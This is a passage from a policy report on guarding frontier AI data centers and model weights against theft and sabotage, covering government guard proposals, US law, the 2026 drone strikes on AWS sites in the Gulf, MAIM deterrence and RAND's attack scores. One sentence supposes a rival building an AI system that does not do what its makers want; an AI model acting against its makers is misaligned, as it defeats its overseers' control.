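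Aschenbrenner wants the same security for the data centers that answer customers' requests as for those that train models. He expects the group that answers requests to become much larger and companies to use it to run automated AI researchers, so a thief could steal the most valuable weights there too. Protecting both groups would require many more guards. If a model ran in 30 data centers with ten round-the-clock posts at each, guarding them would take 1,470 people and cost about $220 million a year under the earlier assumptions. The largest developers could pay that, but they would have trouble finding and vetting so many people quickly.

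He argues that only the government can provide this protection, partly because of the attacker he expects. Once China's leaders understand what advanced AI is worth, he expects them to commit billions of dollars, thousands of employees and, in the extreme, special operations teams. He also argues that the government has several things companies lack: the authority to vet employees intensively, the power to threaten leakers with prison, physical security for data centers, and the expertise of the intelligence agencies.

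Companies can't threaten anyone with prison, and they can learn little about job applicants, as the previous sections described. But they can buy walls, gates and trained guards, as nuclear plant owners do. Aschenbrenner's argument for state involvement is therefore stronger for vetting than for guarding buildings, unless the attackers are soldiers.

He also reports an unnamed security expert's estimate that, even after a crash security program by the company, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could lower China's chances below 10%. This is one person's judgment, with no method that others can check, but it fits RAND's cautious definition of SL5.

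Aschenbrenner does not say how many guards a site should have or who should employ them. He thinks the strongest protection would take "more or less, a government project", so his proposal falls between government guards and a government site. He proposes adding the heavier measures gradually, as foreign spying intensifies. He thinks companies could defend themselves against ordinary economic espionage, and points to quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

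The political response Aschenbrenner expected has come more slowly than the technological progress he forecast. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's dated forecasts, Dubach found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Dubach considered commercial deals and looser export controls a departure from the security crackdown Aschenbrenner had predicted.

### Gladstone's remote sites

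A year later, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the US company Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a plan for a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. The plan draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. In November 2024, they also toured a large AI data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals.

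They found security very uneven, with strict rules against some threats and little protection against others. They think this is because no common framework exists, so operators follow whatever security terms their customers put in the contract. They also argue that cheap sabotage could close a site for months, which is more relevant to preventing destruction than to preventing theft.

They propose building new data centers far from cities, for example in the middle of the country, and staffing them with cleared contractors. A note near the end specifies "high-end professional security services", regular sweeps for unauthorized devices and access only for cleared personnel. The guards would therefore work for private firms, though the project's purpose might suggest a more military force.

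"Cleared" could also mean vetted by a private firm. Harris and Harris consider the government's clearance process much too slow and think well-chosen firms could check backgrounds faster and better. Private firms may well be faster, but they would still struggle to spot a candidate whom a foreign intelligence service had prepared.

A site surrounded by empty land is harder for spies to watch or enter, and an attack on it would harm fewer bystanders. The location is also meant to address the Harrises' worry that local planning records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal how a site works. But the police would be farther away, so the site would need its own full response force.

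They would also keep the main cluster in one region. Intelligence specialists told them that even dedicated cables between distant campuses would be too vulnerable. Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted links between sites but list the links' security against capable states as an open question. A single region needs fewer guard forces but gives a saboteur a single target.

The state's main role in the Gladstone plan is to own and supervise the project. Harris and Harris favor the Department of Energy because it has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. Yet most of the specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a fast-moving project day to day. The department would oversee security, control of the AI and the chain of command, and leave the technical work to the laboratories. The state would also pay directly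 for the security that investors have little reason to fund.

Harris and Harris want security that, while not impregnable, is good enough for the victim to tell who was behind an attack, so that the attacker has to fear retaliation. This is more achievable than defeating an army, since the guards only have to be strong enough to stop hired criminals and alert enough to leave investigators with evidence. Only a government can make the threat of retaliation credible, and it can do so without stationing its own forces at the facility.

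Several teams have studied whether existing data centers could meet this standard, and Harris and Harris report that the teams' preliminary answer is no. If the teams are right, sending government guards to today's sites would help much less than it seems, because the weaknesses in the buildings and equipment would remain.

Some of the evidence for the plan is hard to assess. The published version has long redactions, most of the interviewees are anonymous, and the claim that foreign states regularly stole leading models' weights comes from unnamed insiders. The site visit is stronger evidence, but it covers only one data center and lacks the details readers would need to compare it with others.

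### What the US government has done

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for technical standards for high-security data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. These data centers are for military and intelligence work, not for commercial models. That part of the plan doesn't mention guards. NIST, one of the agencies asked to work on the standards, also left guards out of its July 2026 draft.

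Also in July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private AI data centers, mainly because they had land and power. Some of the department's sites have armed guards for nuclear material, but whether those guards would also protect a tenant's data center depends on the lease.

Bills in Congress have mostly called for security advice. In June 2025, House members introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would direct the NSA to develop an "AI Security Playbook". The playbook would include both "cyber and physical security strategies", according to Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*. The Senate's version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, called for security guidance instead of a playbook.

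A similar requirement became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defense act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The guidance must identify weaknesses, focusing on cybersecurity and the particular difficulties of protecting AI from theft or sabotage. It must also identify the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most. The section does not mention guards, and its passage on detecting and responding to attacks refers only to cyber threats. Companies cooperate voluntarily. The NSA must publish the guidance, but the section sets no deadline and allows a classified version, so any advice on guarding might never become public.

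Two other sections of the same act concern AI that the Pentagon uses or buys. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all of the department's AI systems, covering risks such as counterfeit parts and unauthorized access, according to a Congressional Research Service (2026) summary. Section 1513 is more relevant to guarding because it covers physical security as well as cybersecurity. The Pentagon must write the section's framework into its contract rules, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department would then have to comply.

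The word "host" could extend the framework to the cloud companies whose guards protect rented data centers. The framework could therefore set minimums for guards, checkpoints and response times, which developers' own contracts may not do. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the costs of its requirements against the benefits, according to the summary of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The rules would cover only AI that the Pentagon acquires, so they might not cover a developer's best unreleased model, which may be the one a foreign government wants most.

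By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization act and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). An early House draft included a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models quickly, neither of which concerns guarding buildings (House Armed Services Committee, *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*). A separate Senate bill would have the Pentagon write reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

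In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, and that lawmakers had complained that the White House's strategy was ad hoc. Secrecy is reasonable for details such as patrol times, but it also prevents Congress and the public from judging whether the measures are adequate.

### Other routes to federal protection

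The government could also treat AI as critical infrastructure, as it already does with sectors such as energy. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examines whether AI qualifies. The legal definition, from 2001, covers systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. This definition fits sabotage much better than theft, because a model keeps running normally for its owner after someone copies its weights. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) likewise bases its case on keeping computing available as federal agencies and the armed forces come to depend on AI. A guard force planned on these grounds might protect the power supply well but pay little attention to whether people leave with drives containing model weights.

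In *Compute in America*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker proposes "special compute zones", where the government would speed up energy development for data centers and require adequate security in return. The reason, according to rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, is that the industry invests too little in security against states. This would be a form of inspection, and it would come at a good time, since a developer that still needs power for a new campus can usually change the design cheaply. However, the government would have to keep checking after the power is connected, when it has less to offer.

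The proposals and measures differ in who would do the guarding:

| Proposal or measure | Kind of state involvement | Guards and physical protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's plan | Government guards or a government site | Fortifications and an on-site response team | Proposal from 2024 |
| Harris and Harris's plan | Government ownership, probably with private operators | Private professional guards at remote sites | Proposal from 2025 |
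| AI Action Plan's high-security data centers | Mainly government sites | High security; no mention of guards | Policy announced in July 2025 |
| Data centers on Department of Energy land | Government land, private operators | Depends on the terms for each site | Four sites chosen in July 2025 |
| NSA guidance, section 6601 | Advice | No mention of guards | Law since December 2025 |
| Pentagon purchasing rules, section 1513 | Inspection | Physical security included | Law since December 2025 |
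| Special compute zones | Inspection in return for faster power | "Adequate security" | Proposal |

None of the measures that the US government has adopted clearly puts government guards around a commercial AI company's site.

China offers an example of state protection through controls on people. Harris and Harris cite press reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, made some employees hand in their passports because they might know state secrets. Local officials reportedly phoned recruiters who approached its staff and told them to stop, and would-be investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee. These measures could help keep know-how inside the country. They also give the authorities strong control over the company without the need for guards, but many American researchers would probably resign rather than accept them.

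### Speed and openness

Aschenbrenner accepts that state-level security would slow research, but argues that this is a problem mainly when one company slows down alone. If security slowed one laboratory by 10 percent, its competitors would gain, but if it slowed every American laboratory equally, the country would still advance at 90 percent of its former speed and keep the results. He prefers that to full speed with everything "instantly stolen".

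That comparison assumes that theft is certain without the security and impossible with it. Suppose instead that state protection would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 50 to 10 percent, and that a theft would give a rival six months of progress, roughly the gap between the best closed and open models on Epoch AI's cyber index. The protection would then save an expected 2.4 months a year (0.4 × 6). That would justify a 10 percent slowdown, which loses 1.2 months a year, but not a 25 percent slowdown, which loses three. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that his conclusion depends on how much the security slows the work and how well it prevents theft.

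Guards would cause little of the slowdown in research. If searches at the gate took ten minutes a day, each researcher would lose about 2 percent of an eight-hour day. Isolated networks, SCIFs and strict separation between teams would slow research far more, so a government could guard a facility much more heavily before the delay became a serious objection.

Aschenbrenner also argues that tightening security in stages would disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown later. This also seems true of guards, since a force needs time to recruit, train and learn a site. The argument is weaker as a reason to pay for the full force years before anyone knows how strong it should be.

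The harm from losing openness is harder to estimate. Scientists in a closed facility can't easily publish, consult outsiders or have their mistakes corrected. Aschenbrenner replies with an example from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a reactor. German researchers then measured graphite incorrectly, with nothing to check their result against, and turned to heavy water instead.

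The example is good evidence that secrecy can matter a great deal. But Fermi protected his result by not publishing it, before anyone built a guarded laboratory for the work. The example also shows that secrecy can do harm, since open publication would have corrected the Germans' error. Closed AI laboratories could just as easily miss a mistake in their own safety research.

### Who would control the model

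A government that guards a data center decides who may enter it. In a dispute over how to use a model, officials could bar the developer's staff from entering. Companies and their investors have reason to worry about this, especially if the state contributed little to building the model.

The proposals address this by limiting the state's role. Harris and Harris would let private investors earn returns from models that the project could sell safely. They see little alternative because, by their estimate, the $300 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025 equals almost a fifth of US federal discretionary spending. Depending on private money would give the government some reason to treat its partners well.

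The US government also doesn't need guards to take a model out of use. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. Guards would add to the power the state already has over a developer. Their main effect would probably be to let the state enforce an order within minutes, before a court could consider it.

Both government and private control risk concentrating power. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee who oversaw a superintelligence project could become more powerful than any leader in history. They also report that several people who had worked with the head of one leading laboratory distrusted him. Tight security increases that risk in either case, because fewer people know what a model can do and can object to how someone uses it.

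Their remedies include independent approval for major decisions, protection for whistleblowers and a way to halt the project. They say that some laboratories filter what they tell the government, so they also want overseers to speak directly and constantly with researchers. They borrow from the command of nuclear weapons, where officials have had to balance speed, security and democratic control. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. An officer with a nuclear weapon has very few choices, while someone with access to a capable model can ask it for almost anything.

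A guard force could be part of these checks if it answered to a different authority from the people who run the model, because neither group could then seize the site without the other's help. Guards under the same official as the model's operators would protect that official's control of the model as well as the weights. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Harris and Harris settle who would command the guards, although this may matter more than whether the guards are military.

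### How rivals would see it

Foreign governments may see soldiers around a data center as a sign that the host country is building a weapon there. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to eliminate other threats to humanity because they put national defense ahead of shared survival. On this view, heavier guarding could encourage a rival to speed up its own project or to attack before the guarded project is finished.

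Harris and Harris accept that their plan risks escalation. They argue that superintelligence would threaten rivals enough to provoke retaliation whoever built it, and that its power use would reveal the site. They conclude that if the danger exists regardless, the site should at least be well protected.

That reply is more convincing for guards than for the rest of their plan. They want the project to include offensive operations against rival AI programs from the first day, because they say security alone can't protect it. A foreign government would be right to see those operations as hostile. Fences, searches and a response team threaten nobody outside the site, and a rival that wants to prevent terrorists from stealing powerful models might welcome them. Private guards under public inspection would alarm rivals least, while an army unit would make it easier for an enemy to call the data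 center a military target.

### When the protector is the danger

RAND's example of a military takeover is Myanmar's 2021 coup, when soldiers broke into data centers. Military protection could make such a takeover easier. If the army had already been guarding those buildings, it wouldn't have had to break in, and the soldiers would have known the layout, controlled the cameras and had a list of everyone with access.

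A coup is much less likely in the countries where most frontier developers work, but data centers are spreading to other countries, where soldiers or police guarding a site would normally answer to the host government. A developer that accepted state guards everywhere would have to trust every host government, present and future. Keeping the most valuable weights out of countries with a record of seizing private property would protect them better than any choice of guard.

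Encryption can still protect model weights after a facility is captured. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any backup method of retrieving the encryption keys, so there would be no master key that officials could order the company to use. Soldiers could still force employees to give up their own keys, so a developer would have to divide the keys among people in different places. The company itself could then lose access if enough keys went missing.

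A state can also abuse its role without force. In Operation Rubicon, another of RAND's examples, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made encryption machines. Dozens of countries used the machines to protect their secrets, and the two agencies read those countries' classified information for decades. A government that supplies a developer with guards, inspectors or security equipment would have similar opportunities. RAND separately warns that a company's leaders may agree to give an outside organization access, often covertly, so the staff might never know.

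Even well-intentioned governments can be careless with security. Hackers based in China used a subcontractor's credential to break into the US government's personnel office and steal tens of millions of clearance questionnaires. A file listing the debts and overseas relatives of everyone who guards or handles frontier weights would be a valuable target for the same kind of attack. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks supposedly cut off from the internet accidentally communicated with it about 300 times a year. Developers that accept government vetting or move to a government network should ask for evidence of how well the agency protects its own systems.

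## What guards can and cannot stop when the aim is to destroy the site

Guards, vetting and encryption make model weights harder to copy, but they cannot keep a data center running after a missile strike. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Six months later, the company admitted that it could not recover some customers' data.

### Why a state might destroy a site instead of robbing it

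A government that steals a model leaves the original with its owner, who keeps working on the next one. If the government is six months behind, theft closes the gap at once, but the gap can open again as the owner moves ahead. Shutting the owner's only large site for six months could close the same gap, and the attacker wouldn't need the chips or engineers that running a stolen model requires.

Destruction may therefore appeal most to states with little AI of their own. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), of the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

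Some governments may fear the model itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two motives for sabotage: a rival could gain a strategic advantage, or it could build an AI system that doesn't do what its makers want. Stealing a copy of the model would not prevent the second.

Good protection against theft could make destruction more likely. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could stay competitive by stealing American models even if its own industry fell behind. A developer that made theft impossible would remove that option. A developer approaching SL5 should therefore expect some of its enemies to consider other methods, including destruction, though this is a poor reason to leave weights unguarded.

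In peacetime, most states would probably still rather steal the weights than destroy the site. An attack on a large building is hard to hide, invites retaliation and ends any spying the attacker was doing inside.

To prevent theft, an owner wants few copies of the weights and few ways out of the building, because the theft of even one copy is a complete failure. The harm from destruction depends on how soon work can restart, so an owner preparing for it wants copies and spare computers in several places. RAND's benchmarks cover only theft, and its low score for a military takeover does not measure the risk of a missile strike.

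### The strikes in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, divides its data centers into regions. Each region has several "availability zones", separate sites that back one another up. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three.

On the afternoon of March 1, local time, objects struck a data center in one UAE zone and started a fire, according to AWS's status log (2026). Firefighters cut the power, including the generators. About 17 hours after the first trouble, a second zone began to fail. On March 2, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two UAE facilities and that a strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Reuters (Rajan, 2026, *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE and Bahrain facilities*) and Bloomberg (2026, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*) reported the confirmation.

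The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting did further harm. The outages affected banks, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, as Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported in *Fortune*. AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew steadily worse:

| Date in 2026 | What AWS reported | Expected recovery |
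|---|---|---|
| March 1 | One UAE zone without power | Several hours |
| March 2 | Two UAE zones and one Bahrain facility damaged | At least a day, then "prolonged" |
| April 30 | UAE region unable to support customers reliably | Several months |
| September 15 | Data held only in one UAE zone, or only in Bahrain, beyond recovery | UAE update in the "coming months"; Bahrain update in early 2027 |

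AWS's sites in Bahrain fared worse than those in the UAE. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* describes a second disruption there later in March. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the loss of another zone in April took the whole region offline. AWS acknowledged in a statement on Bahrain, reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, that the damage exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand". Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that AWS could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE.

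In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). AWS's September account of the damage mentions March and April but no July strike, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

Iran was retaliating for a US and Israeli military campaign. Its Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify the role of such centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. As Kahn notes, the US military runs some computing on AWS and reportedly used Anthropic's Claude during its strikes on Iran. AWS wouldn't comment on the Iranian claim, and nobody has shown publicly that the attacks affected American forces. The disrupted services include Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, but AWS's updates don't mention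 frontier weights in the damaged buildings.

### What guards could have done

Guards could not have stopped the drones. Kahn points out that the fences, access controls and cameras at data centers are meant to deal with people on the ground. Ten armed responders of the kind a nuclear plant keeps could have done no more against the drones than two night watchmen, and they might have been in more danger.

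Guards would have been useful afterwards. Someone has to get staff out, account for them, let firefighters in and keep everyone else away. If the power stays off for days, electronic locks and alarms may fail too, leaving guards as the main protection for any surviving disks. Large numbers of builders and engineers then have to enter before the owner has had time to vet them. The constant escorts in the SL5 draft would be impractical during a fire and difficult to sustain through months of repairs. Encryption is more useful here, because a disk taken from the rubble can't be read without its keys.

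A guard force also can't protect everything a site depends on, because electricity, water and data come in from far beyond the fence. Under the earlier assumptions, a team on foot can cover 500 meters in either direction within a five-minute response limit, so protecting 50 kilometers of power line to the same standard would require a team every kilometer. Keeping fifty teams of ten on duty would take about 2,400 guards for that one line. A second supply, reserves on site and a good relationship with the utility's repair crews would be far cheaper.

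Having data elsewhere did help in the Gulf. Most customers in both regions had moved before the losses became permanent. AWS designs its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, so the service kept running when the first UAE zone failed, but it broke down when the second failed. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* concludes that the strikes defeated standard recovery plans based on several zones in one region. It calls the losses simultaneous, but the first two UAE failures were 17 hours apart, which gave an alert customer some time to move.

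Backups work well when failures are independent. If each of three zones independently had a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of losing at least two would be about 0.7 percent. A war raises the risk to all three at once, so that figure is too low for a region within reach of the same enemy.

### Keeping a spare copy without making theft easier

Every backup is another set of weights to guard, so a developer can't simply follow AWS's advice and copy everything to another continent. Backing up a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro over the network would also take more than nine years under RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month.

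Operators could carry encrypted drives to a second, equally well-protected site, much as Thiergart and colleagues propose for large transfers. A weekly trip would limit the loss from a strike to about a week of training, but the guard force would also have to protect a regular convoy.

If every working key is in the building that burns down, the drives stored elsewhere are useless. This is another reason to divide the keys among people at several sites.

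A frontier developer that loses its site might still have a saved copy of its model but be set back by months, because training also takes an enormous number of chips and few companies leave a second cluster of that size idle. An AWS customer with ordinary software could rent space in Europe within days.

### Gladstone's claims about cheap sabotage

A state may not need an air force to put a site out of action. Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI argue that cheap sabotage could disable a large AI data center for months. The Gulf strikes support the claim that an outage could last that long, since AWS had still not fully recovered after six months. They aren't evidence that cheap sabotage could cause such an outage, because Iran used military drones in a war.

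The evidence that sabotage would be cheap is mostly the judgment of the specialists consulted. The details were redacted for good reason, but without them readers can't check whether the weakness exists at other sites, whether the operator has since fixed it, or how often such an attack would succeed. The claim is strong enough to justify having people with similar experience inspect every large site, but not to set the size of a guard force.

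If the Harrises are right, guards matter more here than they did in the Gulf, because they can see, delay and catch a saboteur who has to come to the site. A wider perimeter would help, as would patrols that cover outdoor equipment as carefully as the server hall doors.

### The case for deterrence by sabotage

Some writers think the exposure of AI sites could keep the peace. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument in their reply to critics. In outline, it runs:

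1. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to overpower every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. Rivals couldn't rely on its promises, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could disrupt it, because frontier AI needs huge data centers that are hard to hide or bury, and most laboratories have weak security.
4. Knowing this, each state would hold back from the most dangerous projects.

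The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. They would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and keep physical attacks as a last resort.

Its supporters want governments to agree on which projects would provoke an attack, let each other verify what data centers are doing, and put AI sites far from cities. They also want states to avoid protecting AI development so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise holds that such a system would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and remained able to sabotage them.

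### What the critics say

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could tell when to attack. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research would be a suitable red line, and that by most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague threats can also deter. For example, nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although the US government has never specified exactly what would trigger a nuclear response. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a foreign government would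 have to judge from outside whether a data center was running research agents or answering customers.

As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a state that gave up its project would lose about as much as one whose project a rival destroyed, so it might as well continue and hope its project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still make racing less attractive and push states toward less dangerous methods. That is plausible, but it is a smaller benefit than preventing the race.

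The threat may also lack credibility. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would have to weigh an American lead in AI against the risk of nuclear war. They also expect owners to rebuild destroyed data centers or move training elsewhere. Experience in the Gulf suggests that rebuilding is slow, but that those with another site available can move quickly.

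The strikes are otherwise weak evidence about MAIM. Iran was already at war and attacked sites it associated with enemy operations, with no sign that it was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The strikes show that a state will attack data centers during a war, but it is still unknown whether a state would start a war by attacking them.

### Whether good guards make an attack more dangerous

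Guards and vetting mainly obstruct the milder forms of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. On this view, a rival that could no longer quietly spoil a training run might bomb the building instead.

This is a drawback of strong protection, but it doesn't justify weak guarding. Guarding weak enough to let in a rival's saboteurs would also let in thieves and terrorists, who wouldn't be bound by any agreement between governments. Guards also don't make missiles less effective, so a rival keeps its strongest threat. The argument is stronger against measures that would remove that threat too, such as burying a secret training site under a mountain.

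Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States would harden its AI sites, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Hiding progress seems the worst part, because a rival that can't see any of it has to assume the most threatening case.

### Who should defend against what

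A site's owner can reasonably handle intruders on the ground, but air defense is the responsibility of the state, which has the radar, weapons and authority to bring down aircraft.

| Danger | The owner's part | The state's part |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders on the ground | Guards, barriers, alarms and searches | Police or soldiers if the attackers are too strong |
| Small drones launched nearby | Detection, an alarm and shelter for staff | Legal authority and equipment to stop them |
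| Military drones and missiles | Distant backups, spare capacity and fire protection | Warning, air defense and the threat of retaliation |
| Damage to supplies outside the fence | Reserves and a second supply | Policing and protection of the wider network |

Since the strikes, some experts have called for the state to do more. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom Kahn quotes, said that building heavily in the Middle East might mean "missile defense on data centers". That could make sense for a few very large campuses, but it would be much harder for a model that runs in 30 ordinary data centers, since armed forces also have cities and bases to defend. Even a good defense lets some drones through, and a near miss in Bahrain was enough to cause damage.

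The UAE is considering underground data centers, Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Thick rock would protect servers better than any guard. But Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier sites are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and an underground site would still need power and cooling from the surface.

RAND researchers prefer resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the whole AI ecosystem better able to survive disruption, so that an attack would gain less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Spare capacity doesn't directly threaten anyone, and it also helps after a fire or an earthquake. Supporters of MAIM could object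 that spare capacity weakens a rival's ability to stop a dangerous project. That objection is serious only if the rival's threat was already preventing such projects, which the critics give good reason to doubt.

Location is the one defense against missiles that an owner fully controls. AWS advised customers to move to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region, and a developer can keep its most valuable weights out of likely war zones from the start. Investors may already be considering this risk. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* story published in Hindustan Times, describes the continuing outages as a test of the Gulf's multibillion-dollar plans for AI. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects attacks on data centers to spread beyond the Middle East, so even developers in locations that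 are safe now may need a backup elsewhere.

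## Whether guarding matters next to hacking and insiders

A government that wants to steal a copy of a model and avoid a war can usually try without sending anyone to the building. It can break into the developer's network, tamper with something the developer buys, or pay an employee. If any of these works, the government gets the model without facing the site's ten armed responders.

### The skeptical argument

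A thief can copy weights over a network from another country, and the developer may never find out. An armed raid alerts the developer at once, leaves people and equipment for investigators to trace, and may bring retaliation. A raid would make sense for a state only if it wanted the model very badly and had run out of other methods.

Hacking is routine work for an intelligence service. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and notes that most campaigns by skilled state hackers go undiscovered for years. Tools that a state builds for one target often work on others, so attacking an AI company as well takes little extra effort. Hackers can also reach a target through its suppliers. The attack on the software company SolarWinds also affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon, and guards at those sites would not have detected it.

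Guards also use money that could go toward these other problems. Under the earlier assumptions, the 49 guards for ten round-the-clock posts cost about $7.4 million a year. The same money would pay for about 24 security engineers at an assumed $300,000 each, almost a quarter of the 100-person security team that RAND recommends at SL4. A skeptic can accept that guards help and still argue that the engineers would help more.

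### How RAND scored the quiet methods

RAND's scores, which run from 1 to 5, mostly support the skeptic. An armed break-in scores 2 for OC4 attackers and 4 for OC5. The quieter methods score higher:

| Method | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly found software flaws | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers of services and equipment | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 5 |
| Planted job candidates | 3 | 5 |

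For OC4 attackers, who carry out standard state operations, nine of RAND's 38 methods score 5, meaning they are very likely to work, and none of them is in its physical access category. For OC5 attackers, who carry out the few top-priority state operations, 20 methods score 5 and an armed break-in is close behind at 4. The skeptical argument is therefore weaker for top-priority operations than for standard ones, which a developer should expect most often.

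The comparison is limited because the scores assume a target at SL1. They don't show which way in is easiest once a company has closed the obvious ones.

Success also means only progress toward the weights, not necessarily obtaining them. If a theft over the network took four steps in a row, each with an 85 percent chance of success, every step would score 5, but the whole theft would succeed only about 52 percent of the time (0.85⁴). A break-in might need more or fewer steps, depending on what the intruders find inside.

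The scores include the attacker's willingness to act, but RAND asked whether the attacker would go ahead "when necessary to steal model weights". A break-in is rarely necessary while quieter methods work, so armed break-ins should be even rarer today than a score of 2 suggests. They should become more likely as developers close the other routes.

The experts mostly agreed about hacking but disagreed widely about physical access, suppliers and the recruitment of insiders. The scores of 5 for software flaws are therefore fairly reliable, while the gap between the scores for bribery and an armed break-in is much less certain.

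Most of what guards do is also different from stopping people who storm the building, because intruders can enter quietly. RAND scored directly reaching sensitive machines at 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, and defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms at 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. In one of RAND's examples, attackers posed as overnight cleaners at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and tampered with its computers, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. An alert, unarmed guard with a list of that night's cleaners could have stopped them.

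RAND gave still higher scores, 4 and 5, to reaching company devices away from the site, in places such as employees' homes and hotel rooms, where a data center's guards offer no protection.

### The record of leaks and thefts

The known cases also favor the skeptic. The two leaks that RAND cites involved a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which treats theft separately from leaks, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Other losses have involved documents, internal systems or a model's abilities:

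| Case | What outsiders obtained | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Model weights | Leak |
| Mistral, 2024 | Model weights | Leak |
| OpenAI, 2023 | No confirmed loss of weights | Breach by someone OpenAI believed was acting alone |
| Google, reported in 2024 | More than 500 documents about chip design | Employee |
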